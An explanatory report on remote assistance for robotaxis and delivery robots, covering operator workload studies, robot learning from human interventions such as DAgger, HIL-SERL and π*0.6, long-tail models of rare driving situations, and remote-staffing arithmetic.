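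The researchers had drivers of automated cars in mind, but remote assistants are in much the same position as people who look at a screen without knowing what happened in the last minute. The result helps explain why the industry has assistants answer questions rather than drive. Someone who answers in a few seconds may know where the cars are but not how fast they are moving, which is safe enough if the software handles the timing. The result also suggests that staff may make more mistakes if a company presses them for quick answers.

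What happened before a remote assistant connects also matters. An assistant who had joined the May 8 incident just after the officer disappeared from view would have seen the same clear intersection that the car detected. A replay of the preceding seconds would help, but watching it takes time.

Performance also depends on how many machines a person handles. In *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009), Wang, Lewis and colleagues had participants search a simulated disaster site with four, eight or 12 robots. Those who had to direct both the robots' paths and their cameras did best with eight. As the number of robots grew, their workload rose and each robot contributed less.

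This limit of around eight to 12 robots is relevant to delivery companies whose operators watch several robots by video. Coco hopes to have each operator oversee ten robots, which is within the range where performance began to decline, although its robots need much less direction than those in the experiment. The limit does not apply to a Waymo assistant, who answers one car at a time while the rest drive themselves. A more relevant study for robotaxis would vary how often requests arrive and how similar they are, and measure wrong answers as well as waiting time. The companies could run such a study using their own logs.

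### Rescues that leave no record

As with the sidewalk robots, these incidents became public because something went wrong. Nobody files a report when a remote assistant correctly tells a car that a bus has its signals on.

Whether a failure comes to light also depends on whether someone outside the company records it. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms, and the school district reported 19 violations. NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation after a media report of a Waymo driving around a bus in Atlanta, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. A wrong answer about a delivery truck or a closed driveway would probably leave no record outside the company.

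The public sometimes learns about useful remote help only because investigators are looking into a crash. This happened in January 2026, after a Waymo near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a child in the street, causing minor injuries. A remote assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until the police came, according to the NTSB. The assistant could not have prevented the collision, but did what a responsible driver would do afterward.

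The power cut offers a better glimpse of ordinary remote help, since more than 1,500 long stops ended with the cars driving on. But the number of stops that remote help resolved is uncertain. Waymo pointed out that nobody can be sure the help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. The company released the count voluntarily but still claims confidentiality for the same data in its regular reports.

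One documented error is not enough to show how often Waymo's remote assistants are wrong. If each of the 70 assistants on duty answers between six and 60 requests an hour, the plausible range for the February staffing figures, they answer roughly 70,000 to 700,000 a week. A single wrong answer about a school bus in that volume would be an excellent record, but a poor one if there were hundreds of other wrong answers that no camera caught. Tesla's crash rate is also unclear, because its five crashes might come from a few hundred remote drives or from tens of thousands.

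Regulators could avoid this problem by drawing a random sample of requests and having outside reviewers watch the recordings. For each request, the reviewers would note whether the car needed help, whether the answer was right and what the car then did. That would measure both wrong advice and successful rescues. It would still miss the closed lanes, so the reviewers would also need a sample of driving in which no car had asked for help.

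## Experiments on robots that learn from human interventions

Incident reports show how remote help goes wrong, but not whether it gradually makes itself unnecessary. The scaffolding view predicts that it will, and the argument for this prediction has four premises:

1. An intervention marks something the software could not do.
2. The person's correction is useful training data.
3. Training on corrections makes the software fail less often.
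4. A company can repeat the process until human help is no longer worth its cost.

Researchers have tested parts of this argument on video games, a test car and robot arms. Their experiments give good evidence that corrections reduce failures when a robot practices one task in one setting. They give much weaker evidence that interventions reveal the failures that matter most. No experiment described here continued training on corrections until the system was as reliable as a robotaxi needs to be.

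### Why copying good driving is not enough

The simplest way to learn from people is behavior cloning, in which the software learns to predict a person's actions from the sensor data. But good drivers rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. If the software steers slightly wrong, it reaches a position the driver never reached, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

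*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly such errors can add up. Suppose a task has T steps and, in situations the expert would encounter, the software has a probability ε of choosing differently from the expert at each step. A mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil the rest of the task, up to T steps. If the penalty for each spoiled step is at most 1, the expected extra penalty can be as high as T²ε.

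Their alternative is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the software learns to copy the expert.
2. The software performs the task, and the expert records the right action for each situation it reaches.
3. The software trains again on all the data so far.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the researchers keep the version that performs best.

The software now learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to. Under the assumptions of Ross and colleagues, the extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. The table uses ε = 0.001 and u = 5 and leaves out the constant.

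| Steps in the task | Bound for behavior cloning (T²ε) | Bound for DAgger (uTε) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 40 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 |

At 1,000 steps, the bound for behavior cloning equals the cost of getting every step wrong, so it guarantees nothing. Both bounds describe worst cases, and behavior cloning often does better. The two error rates also differ in meaning. DAgger's ε covers the more varied situations that the software's own actions lead to, so it may be larger.

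DAgger's guarantee also depends on mistakes being recoverable. When a car has drifted a little to the left, an expert can quickly correct it, so u is small, but nobody can undo a collision or a dropped glass. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u is as large as T and the advantage over behavior cloning disappears. The proof also requires strong convexity, a mathematical property that deep neural networks generally lack, so the bound is only a guide for modern robots.

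Ross and colleagues tested both methods on a kart-racing game. With behavior cloning, training on more laps from a human player did not make the kart fall off the track less often, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

In a Super Mario game, the teacher was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so software that copied it never learned what to do once Mario was stuck against one. DAgger fixed this problem, but even with corrections from a near-perfect teacher, its best version covered an average of only 3,030 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, perhaps because the learning software was a simple linear model.

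### Letting the person decide when to step in

DAgger is awkward for human teachers because they may have to steer while the software controls the car. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people steer worse when the car does not respond to them normally. In this human-gated version, the software drives until the person sees danger. The person then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the software. Only these recoveries go into the new training data.

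Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each method they compared started with 10,000 recorded human actions and was given up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In about a kilometer of testing, the car trained by behavior cloning had one collision and left the road six times. With DAgger it had one collision and left the road once, and with HG-DAgger it had no collisions and stayed on the road. Kelly and colleagues caution that this is too little driving for firm conclusions.

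The takeovers also helped identify situations in which the software was more likely to fail. Kelly and colleagues trained several neural networks together and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They then set a threshold based on how much the networks disagreed when the person took over. In simulation, the collision rate was about 12 times higher when the car started in a situation above the threshold than when it started below it. A company could use interventions in the same way to determine when a robot should request help, which would address the problem of cars failing to request it.

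Learning from interventions works only if someone notices the danger in time. Kelly and colleagues rule out using their method where a person cannot quickly recognize and respond to an unsafe situation. A safety driver can usually do this, but a remote assistant cannot, because they look only after the car sends a request.

Later systems apply the idea to robots that are already doing useful work. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) presents Sirius, in which a person watches a robot arm and takes over when necessary. The system keeps retraining on the data this produces, and weights its training examples according to the interventions. With this supervision, the robot can work reliably before its software can do so alone, much as a robotaxi does with a safety driver, but someone has to watch it all the time.

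*ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that detects failures by itself and calls a person. After two rounds of retraining, its intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. ARMADA needed more help than Sirius at the start, which left more room for improvement. Still, the result supports the premise that training on corrections reduces the need for them. It also suggests that software can take over detecting failures before it takes over correcting them.

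### Corrections combined with trial and error

A robot that only copies a person's corrections is unlikely to become better than that person. Reinforcement learning can overcome this limit through trial and error, but a robot that starts with no prior training may never succeed by chance.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that trains robots with human help. The robot first received 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task. It then practiced while a person watched and occasionally took over with a 3D mouse. A separate program judged from camera images whether each attempt had succeeded.

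The table compares some of their results with HG-DAgger, which received the same number of practice attempts and interventions but could only copy.

| Task | Training time | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
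| Picking up and plugging in a USB connector | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

The robot was trained separately on 12 tasks, which took about two hours each on average. A person had to be present for roughly that long, but spent most of the time watching rather than correcting. Interventions eventually fell to zero, and the robot then succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each task. The fall in interventions would be weak evidence on its own, because the operators deliberately stepped in less as the robot improved. Even with the perfect test results, the true failure rate on each task could be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

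Luo and colleagues also tested training without corrections. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the success rate was 48% for the memory card and zero for the dashboard, but still 100% for flipping an object in a pan. This is the best evidence here that corrections add something demonstrations lack, though not on every task. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks.

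These are narrow achievements. The robot learned each task separately, often with the part already in its gripper, and in some tasks a person had to reset the scene between attempts.

### Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has tried a similar approach on longer chores, with a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, then improved it on each chore as follows:

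1. The robot attempts the chore, sometimes with an expert who can take over remotely, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded.
2. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. This prediction shows which actions brought the robot closer to success than expected, and the system labels these actions positive and the rest negative. It labels every human correction positive.
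4. The main model trains on all the data together with the labels. When the robot works, it receives the instruction to act in the "positive" way.

Failed attempts are therefore useful too, because the model learns which actions to avoid.

| Chore | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | 50% more items per hour; success above 90% |
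| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Output more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success below 90% |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | Output more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success above 90% |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Output doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labeling |

Amin and colleagues report the number of attempts, but not the hours people worked. If every attempt with corrections lasted as long as the test rules allowed, remote operators spent about 24 hours on espresso, 40 on varied laundry and 120 on boxes. These estimates exclude the time spent giving the original demonstrations, judging attempts and resetting the scene.

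The robot also made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The box experiment is the closest of these to commercial work, because the boxes were for real packaging in a factory. But at a success rate of about 90%, roughly one box in ten still needs attention. Most of those failures happened because the robot ran out of time, so a factory with a slower line might need less help.

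Amin and colleagues use human corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone. Corrections have limits, they write, because taking over disrupts the robot's work, and even experts correct it inconsistently and cannot teach it finer qualities such as speed this way.

The T-shirt result is especially relevant to the scaffolding view because the robot improved in those two rounds without any corrections. In a separate test meant to stop the robot from folding a shirt with its collar facing down, success reached 97%. The main text attributes this result to reinforcement learning alone, but an appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed.

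Human help could therefore be temporary, as the scaffolding view holds, but for a different reason. A robot that already succeeds fairly often may learn more from its own attempts than from human interventions, though it would still need someone or something to judge those attempts.

### Return on human effort

A company with thousands of robots also has to decide which of them its staff should help. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, propose a measure called return on human effort. For N robots and M people, it is the expected value of

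(M ÷ N) × total reward ÷ (1 + total time people spend helping)

In the experiments, the reward is the number of completed tasks, and one unit of help is 100 time steps. The return is the number of people per robot times the reward, divided by one plus the units of help. Suppose 10 people look after 100 robots, which complete 2,000 tasks with 199 units of help. The return is 0.1 × 2,000 ÷ 200, or 1. If the robots later complete another 2,000 tasks with only 99 units, the return for that period is 2. A robot that finishes more tasks by constantly calling for help may not improve the return.

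Hoque and colleagues compared several rules for assigning help to 100 simulated robots with 10 supervisors. Their rule prioritizes robots that are stuck, then those whose software is uncertain, and then those at risk of getting stuck. Its return was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. During an initial period, however, the rule leaves stuck robots where they are so that supervisors can teach the others. A robotaxi company can't leave its cars blocking intersections while its staff collect better training data, even if doing so may be efficient in a simulation.

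The supervisors in the simulation were also trained programs rather than people. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the new rule again did best, but by a small margin. The formula assumes all supervisors are equally good, understand every scene perfectly and can switch between robots instantly. It also leaves out the time they spend waiting for requests, which a company must pay for. Waymo's figure of about 34 rides per assistant-hour includes waiting time, so it is closer to a measure of labor cost.

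As robots improve, people have to watch them for longer to find each useful correction. In the HG-DAgger experiment, the last round produced fewer corrections than planned because the software seldom needed any. If a robot takes ten minutes to assemble a box and fails once in ten attempts, a person watching it sees a failure every 100 minutes on average. If it fails once in 10,000 attempts, the average rises to nearly 1,700 hours.

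Corrections also become harder to give. Amin and colleagues found that an expert could hardly correct their robot once it folded T-shirts about as fast as the expert did. Experts can therefore help less when the remaining failures become rare.

A large fleet encounters rare events more often, which partly solves the problem of their scarcity. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week in early 2026, so an event that happens once per million miles would occur about four times a week. Software that detects its own failures would also save people from watching thousands of uneventful hours. But those four events may all be different, and each may need its own fix. Whether such events ever run out is a separate mathematical question.

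Even if a company continues until help is no longer worth its cost, the help does not necessarily end, as the remarks by Cruise's chief executive about cost suggested. As each correction becomes more expensive, the company is more likely to stop early.

Researchers in 2026 were still looking for ways to get more out of each correction. *ReF-HIL*, published in September 2026, tests a method on five real tasks, including precision assembly and handling soft objects. Two years after HIL-SERL, this approach still relies on people to start and guide the learning. Each task begins with 20 successful human demonstrations, and a person continues to correct the robot as it practices.

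### What remote answers can teach

In most of these experiments, people watched the robot and moved it directly. Robotaxi assistants usually do neither, so their work may be much less useful for training.

One difference is the amount of information in a correction. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, and a choice among eight paths at most three. Physical Intelligence's robot has two six-joint arms with grippers and receives new positions 50 times a second, so a ten-second correction contains about 7,000 numbers. Many are nearly the same as the ones before, but together they show how to carry out a recovery. An assistant who approves a path across the center line doesn't show the car how to drive it or explain why it is acceptable.

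A remote operator's short answer can still be valuable if it supplies what the software lacks. For example, a correct "yes" or "no" about whether a school bus has its signals on is a good label for the car's images, and the software can already stop the car. Remote answers may therefore help more with recognizing things than with moving around them.

The more serious problem is that the log of remote answers omits mistakes the car makes without first requesting help, such as driving into a closed freeway lane. It also includes many precautionary questions about scenes the car could have handled alone. So for remote assistance, the premise that interventions mark the software's failures is only partly true, and it is least true for confident mistakes. A company can find those mistakes in other data, such as crash reports, police complaints and passenger feedback.

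People also disagree with one another, and the same person can be inconsistent. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that people act partly from memory, so an expert may respond differently to the same situation on two occasions. In Hoque and colleagues' test with real robot arms, people chose arbitrarily when two ways of pushing a block were equally good, and the software remained uncertain even though it needed no help.

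Such disagreement can be dangerous when a model averages its examples. If half the assistants steer a car to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, the average path goes straight into it. Some models can represent several good choices separately, but they can still perform poorly. In the HIL-SERL study, one such model trained on 200 demonstrations inserted the memory card only 27% of the time.

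Reinforcement learning is a better answer, because it can judge a human action by its result. But the method used for π\*0.6 labels every correction as positive, on the assumption that experts' corrections are good. A robotaxi company that treated its remote workers' answers the same way would have wrongly taught its software that the school bus in Austin had no active signals.

Improvements may also fail to carry over to new places. *Semantics-to-Contact* (November 2026) notes that recent methods using human intervention do not explicitly deal with changes in what the robot sees. When Luo and colleagues moved a target and forced a gripper open, the robot recovered, but it was in a familiar workspace. *ARMADA* reports a more relevant test, in which robots collected towel-folding data in three scenes and researchers evaluated the retrained model in a fourth. Physical Intelligence's laundry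 run in an unfamiliar home is also encouraging. Neither comes close to showing that corrections from Phoenix would help a car in a Singapore monsoon.

### Learning without remote staff

If remote staff are poor teachers, companies can train their robots in other ways, of which simulation is the most established. Simulation lets software make mistakes that would be too dangerous or too rare on the road, and the teacher can be another program. The planner in the Mario experiment had information the learner lacked, and the supervisors in Hoque and colleagues' simulation were already fully trained on the task. Programs like these don't tire and can correct thousands of robots at once.

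World models, which 1X and Pony.ai both use, extend this idea by learning from recordings, so engineers don't have to program every detail. Neither method guarantees that the failures robots meet in the real world will appear in simulation. A simulator that models glass as visible to every sensor would not have revealed the problem Serve and Coco had with bus shelters. Someone has to discover such a gap in the real world before the simulator can produce thousands of variations of it.

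Tesla can also collect data from the cars its customers drive every day, which gives it far more examples than a robotaxi fleet alone could produce. Like the kart player's laps, careful everyday driving seldom shows how to recover from the software's mistakes. The data is more useful when an owner supervising Tesla's driver-assistance software takes over. This is close to HG-DAgger on a very large scale, because the owner watches the road and can intervene without being asked.

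Owners also take over because they are impatient, want to park somewhere else or dislike a lane change. Tesla would have to separate these takeovers from real corrections, perhaps by simulating what the car would have done next. Even so, owners' corrections seriously challenge the idea that robotaxi staff supply the essential data, since a company could use what it learned from its customers to eliminate its remote assistants.

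A robotaxi company could have an AI model answer its cars' requests for help. The model could run in a data center, where it could be much larger than the software in a car, and it could take a few seconds to review the video from before the request. It could answer hundreds of cars at once during a power cut like the one in San Francisco, as long as the network still worked.

Remote answers are better suited to training this model than to teaching a car to drive. Errors in behavior cloning compound because each action changes what the software sees next. A question about a school bus has only one step, so T is 1 and both T²ε and Tε equal ε. A model that copies the assistants would err about as often in use as in testing, if new requests resemble the old ones. Waymo would have plenty of examples, since its assistants probably answer at least 70,000 requests a week.

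The model would also copy the assistants' mistakes unless someone checked the answers. If its training data overlapped with the car's, it might misread the same unusual scenes, and its second opinion would add little. People could handle the requests on which the model was uncertain, but they would never see its confident wrong answers, just as they get no chance to correct a car that does not ask for help.

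A company could test such a model on old requests before letting it answer new ones. Outside reviewers would decide the correct answers from the full recordings, without seeing the assistant's or the model's answers. The comparison should count dangerous errors separately, because a model that is right more often than people could still be worse if its mistakes send cars past stopped school buses.

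If the model passed, the number of human assistants could fall sharply even if the cars requested help as often as before. A steady request rate would then no longer be evidence for the permanence view, and outsiders would need to know how many requests were still answered by a person.

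## Mathematical models of rare situations and remote staffing

Training experiments can't show whether robots will ever stop meeting situations that are new to them. In November 2018 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that autonomous vehicles would never be able to drive in all conditions. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019), a study of how to staff remote centers, cites his remark as one reason to expect that the cars will keep relying on people. Whether he was right depends on how many kinds of situation exist and how quickly their frequencies fall from the common kinds to the rare ones.

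### When unseen situations run out

Suppose a car meets one situation per mile, drawn at random from a fixed list of types, where type i has probability p<sub>i</sub>. A car needs help with a type only if no car in the fleet has met it before. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyzes the same model for a program that only memorizes examples.

The probability that the fleet does not encounter type i in its first n miles is (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>, and the probability that it then encounters that type on the next mile is p<sub>i</sub>. The probability that it encounters an unseen type on the next mile is therefore the sum of p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup> over all types.

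If there are m equally common types, this sum is about e<sup>−n/m</sup>. With 10,000 types, the chance of a new situation is 37% after 10,000 miles, about one in 22,000 after 100,000 miles and practically zero after a million. New situations therefore run out, which must happen for the scaffolding view to be correct.

The result is different if the list never ends and p<sub>i</sub> falls in proportion to i<sup>−a</sup>, with a above 1 so that the probabilities can add up to 1. Leaving out constants, the calculation goes as follows:

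1. After n miles, the fleet has probably met the types with a probability above 1/n and missed most of those below it.
2. The boundary lies at the rank k where k<sup>−a</sup> = 1/n, so k = n<sup>1/a</sup>.
3. The types beyond rank k have a total probability proportional to k<sup>−(a−1)</sup>.
4. Replacing k with n<sup>1/a</sup> gives n<sup>−(1−1/a)</sup>, the chance per mile of an unseen type.

Hutter's more careful calculation gives the same exponent. If a = 2, the chance of meeting an unseen case falls as one over the square root of the mileage, so driving 100 times as many miles cuts that chance to a tenth. But if the fleet also drives 100 times as far each week, it meets ten times as many unseen cases a week.

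| How p<sub>i</sub> falls | Unseen cases per mile after 100 times the miles | Unseen cases per week if weekly mileage also grows 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| As i<sup>−1.5</sup> | 4.6 times fewer | 22 times as many |
| As i<sup>−2</sup> | 10 times fewer | 10 times as many |
| As i<sup>−3</sup> | 22 times fewer | 4.6 times as many |
| Exponentially | 100 times fewer | About the same |

*Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) proves that, for any endless list of types, the number discovered grows without limit but more slowly than the number of draws. A fleet would therefore keep meeting new situations, but the average number of new ones per mile would shrink toward zero. This doesn't quite match either factual view of human fallback. The permanence view predicts a request rate that levels off above zero, which a fixed list of types can't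 produce, however many rare types it includes.

### What the model leaves out

The most doubtful assumption is that the fleet learns to handle a type of situation after one encounter. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again after a recall meant to stop them, and they kept passing school buses after a software fix. With a = 2, if the fleet had to meet each type 100 times before handling it, the chance of meeting an unlearned type would be about ten times higher at any large mileage. That chance would still fall tenfold with every hundredfold increase in miles.

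The model also treats the miles as independent draws. During a storm or a parade, cars encounter many related situations at once, so a million miles in one city in one summer may reveal fewer types of situation than the formula predicts.

Memorization is a pessimistic assumption, because a driver who has seen a fallen branch can usually cope with a fallen ladder. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies software that learns shared parts instead of whole examples. In its model, rules combine small parts into larger ones, some rules are much rarer than others, and the software gets an example wrong if it hasn't learned every rule involved. Learning the parts requires far less data than memorizing every combination. But if the frequencies of the rules follow a power law, the formula for large amounts of data gives the same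 exponent as Hutter's. Generalization in this model therefore reduces the error at every amount of data, but doesn't make the error fall any faster once there is a lot of data. Other kinds of generalization might do better.

### Koopman's heavy tail and his critics

Koopman applied this kind of reasoning to autonomous vehicles in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). Companies improve their cars by driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. Koopman warned that if surprises have a heavy tail, this process may never make the cars acceptably safe, because each fix removes only a tiny part of the remaining risk. He concluded that the cars must be able to detect unfamiliar situations and stay safe in them. In *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash* (2018), a post on a system-safety mailing list, Squair wrote that a company that multiplies its fleet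 starts to see events that were too rare to show up before.

In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million tickets would probably never see a jackpot, although it is the most important outcome. He adds that a situation can be new even if everything in it is familiar. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then go, even if a pedestrian is leaning on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay until the worker turns the sign around.

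Koopman argues that companies need to catch enough rare situations to make the remaining risk acceptable, which he thinks is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. He also describes remote assistants as the industry's unspoken admission that it can't catch every such situation. That goes too far, because a company that expected to solve the problem in five years would also employ assistants in the meantime.

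*What's hard about long tails*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes the stronger claim that fixing problems as they arise can't handle a long tail. Its example is a hypothetical fire insurer whose claims follow a power law with an infinite average. The insurer prevents each kind of fire after it happens once, which eliminates 95% of fires, but its expected loss is still infinite because the largest fires remain.

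One reader of the essay pointed out that an insurer can't lose more than the value of everything it covers, and that a limit of $10 billion would make the company profitable. The essay's author agreed that real long-tail problems usually come from many unrelated events, each with limited consequences. This describes robotaxis better, since a single crash does limited harm. Another reader objected that a large number of possible failures "doesn't make them likely, just numerous". A third argued that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate drops below some threshold, which repeated testing and repair might achieve.

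The threshold objection is the strongest, because a car doesn't need to have seen every situation. How long it takes to reach the threshold depends on a. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026. If a = 2, its cars would have to drive 100 times as many miles, or about 27 billion, to encounter new situations a tenth as often. At four million miles a week, that would take about 130 years. A fleet of 20,000 cars, each driving as much as Waymo's cars did in February, would need about 19 years. If a = 3, the larger fleet would need about six years. These estimates count only road miles, and simulation could shorten them if it included the right situations.

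Nobody has published a good estimate of *a* for driving situations. According to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), researchers often discussed the long tail without defining it or analyzing its properties. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, report that a power law with one or two parameters describes rare behavior by both human drivers and automated vehicles. This makes heavy tails in traffic more plausible, but they measured how vehicles behave, not how many kinds of situation software can't handle.

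### Roads and customs that change

A fixed list of types also omits new ones that arise as cities redesign intersections, manufacturers sell new kinds of scooter, and police adopt new signals. Koopman's examples of local knowledge include road closures for foot races, students running across a busy road from their buses just before class, and the "Pittsburgh left", a local habit of turning left ahead of oncoming traffic. A car can't learn a custom from data recorded before the custom existed, or from cities that don't have it.

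Suppose 20 new types of situation appear each week in the cities a fleet serves, and the fleet needs help once with each. At four million miles a week, that adds one request per 200,000 miles. More past data would not reduce this rate. If the fleet stopped growing, its request rate would therefore level off above zero, as the permanence view predicts.

However, 20 requests a week would occupy one person for less than an hour. Expanding to more cities would add requests, but doubling the number of cars in the same cities would not, because one car's experience would serve the whole fleet. A company can also learn of some changes before its cars encounter them, for example from a city's list of planned road closures. Change is therefore a good reason to expect that some help will always be needed, but not that it will take many people.

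### Data that could reveal the curve

Outsiders could use a log of requests to estimate the chance that the next request will be of a type not yet seen, without knowing how many types exist. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) calls this probability the "missing mass" and derives confidence intervals for estimates of it. The Good–Turing estimator, a standard method, divides the number of types that occurred exactly once by the sample size. If reviewers sorted a million requests into types and found 2,000 types that occurred only once, the next request would have about a 0.2% chance of being of a new type.

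Repeating the calculation as the mileage grew would show how steeply the curve falls. A quicker test is to track the share of observed types that have occurred only once. If the frequencies follow a power law, this share approaches 1/a in a large sample. A share that stayed near one half would suggest a = 2, while one that fell toward zero would suggest a short list of types or a very thin tail.

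The result depends on how reviewers define a type. If every change in lighting counts as a new type, every request is new, and if there are only ten broad categories, new types run out within a day. The reviewers would have to set their categories before looking at the data. As in an audit of remote answers, they would also need a sample of driving without requests.

A company could publish this without revealing individual trips. It would need to give, for each month and city, the miles driven, the number of requests that people answered, and how many types of request occurred once, twice or more often.

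Existing public data is a poor basis for estimating how many remote staff are needed. Daw and colleagues based their staffing estimates on California's reports of disengagements, when a test car's automated driving ended and a person took over. The reports gave one disengagement per 11,154 miles for Waymo and one per 5,205 miles for Cruise. In 2023, Cruise confirmed that its driverless cars were starting a remote session every four to five miles, more than 1,000 times as often as its reported disengagements. The two counts measure different events, so neither is necessarily wrong, but a staffing plan based on disengagements could provide far too few people.

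### What a clean record proves

A company that wants to remove its helpers may point to a long period without a serious accident. If an event happens at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e<sup>−rn</sup>, which drops to 5% when rn is about 3. So zero events in n miles rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/n.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organization RAND, applied this kind of reasoning to traffic deaths. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the figure *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes from the report. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed about 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3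 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2016).

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. They were right about testing before release, but commercial service has since produced the miles needed. At four million miles a week, Waymo would have passed 275 million in July 2026. The simple rule applies only if nobody died during those miles, regardless of who was at fault.

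| Deaths in the record | Highest rate compatible with 271 million miles, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to rule out the human rate of 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers by a particular margin takes many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites estimates of five billion miles from RAND for a 20% improvement and 30 billion from Mobileye for 99.9%. It criticizes these models for using a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. This criticism doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from a zero-event calculation that doesn't use a Gaussian.

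Even a clean record would not show that a company can remove its helpers, partly because the miles were driven with helpers available. A company that ended remote help would have to start a new count, and at four million miles a week it would need about 69 weeks to reach 275 million miles. A fleet of 20,000 cars could get there in about ten weeks.

The other is that the rule limits the rate of only one kind of event, and all unseen situations together may be much more common. If a particular situation has not occurred in a million miles, it probably occurs less than three times per million miles. But if p<sub>i</sub> is exactly proportional to i<sup>−2</sup>, all the unseen types together would come up about 690 times per million miles. A company could truthfully say that each unseen type of situation is extremely rare, even if its cars met one of them about every 1,400 miles.

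### Why averages don't set the headcount

The long tail of rare situations determines whether a fleet needs anyone available, but not how many people it needs. Under the same assumptions as in the last example, a fleet that had driven 271 million miles and was adding four million a week would meet about 170 new types of situation a week. At one minute each, these would take less than three hours of work a week. Unless the tail is much heavier than assumed here, most of the roughly 70 assistants Waymo had on duty must have been there for other reasons, such as familiar requests, precautionary checks and surges in demand.

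Surges in requests affect how many remote assistants a fleet needs, as an example with invented inputs shows. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The fleet sends 1,500 requests an hour, which is 12.5 hours of work, so 12.5 assistants are busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number of busy assistants varies with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and a staff of 23 would be enough about 99.75% of the time.

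If every car sent a request at the same moment, 70 assistants would need about 21 minutes to answer them all. It would take 300 assistants to answer everyone within five minutes, and 1,500 to do so within one minute. Such a surge would barely change the average number of requests per day.

Queues can also last as long as their cause does. If 829 cars, the number in the area of San Francisco's blackout, each reached a dark traffic light after every two minutes of driving, they would need more than 300 answers a minute. Seventy assistants can give 140. Each car would end up waiting about three and a half minutes at every intersection for a free assistant.

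Daw and colleagues analyze requests that arrive in batches. In the system they have in mind, a car approaching a difficult scene sends its data ahead, a simulator generates many possible futures, and a crowd of remote workers responds to all of them before the car arrives. Many cars requesting help at once would create a similar burst of work. Their formula gives the effect of batches on the variation in workload in the example above, where the average remains 12.5 busy assistants.

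| Requests arriving together | Standard deviation | Average plus three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 23 assistants |
| 10 | 8.3 | 37 assistants |
| 100 | 25 | 88 assistants |

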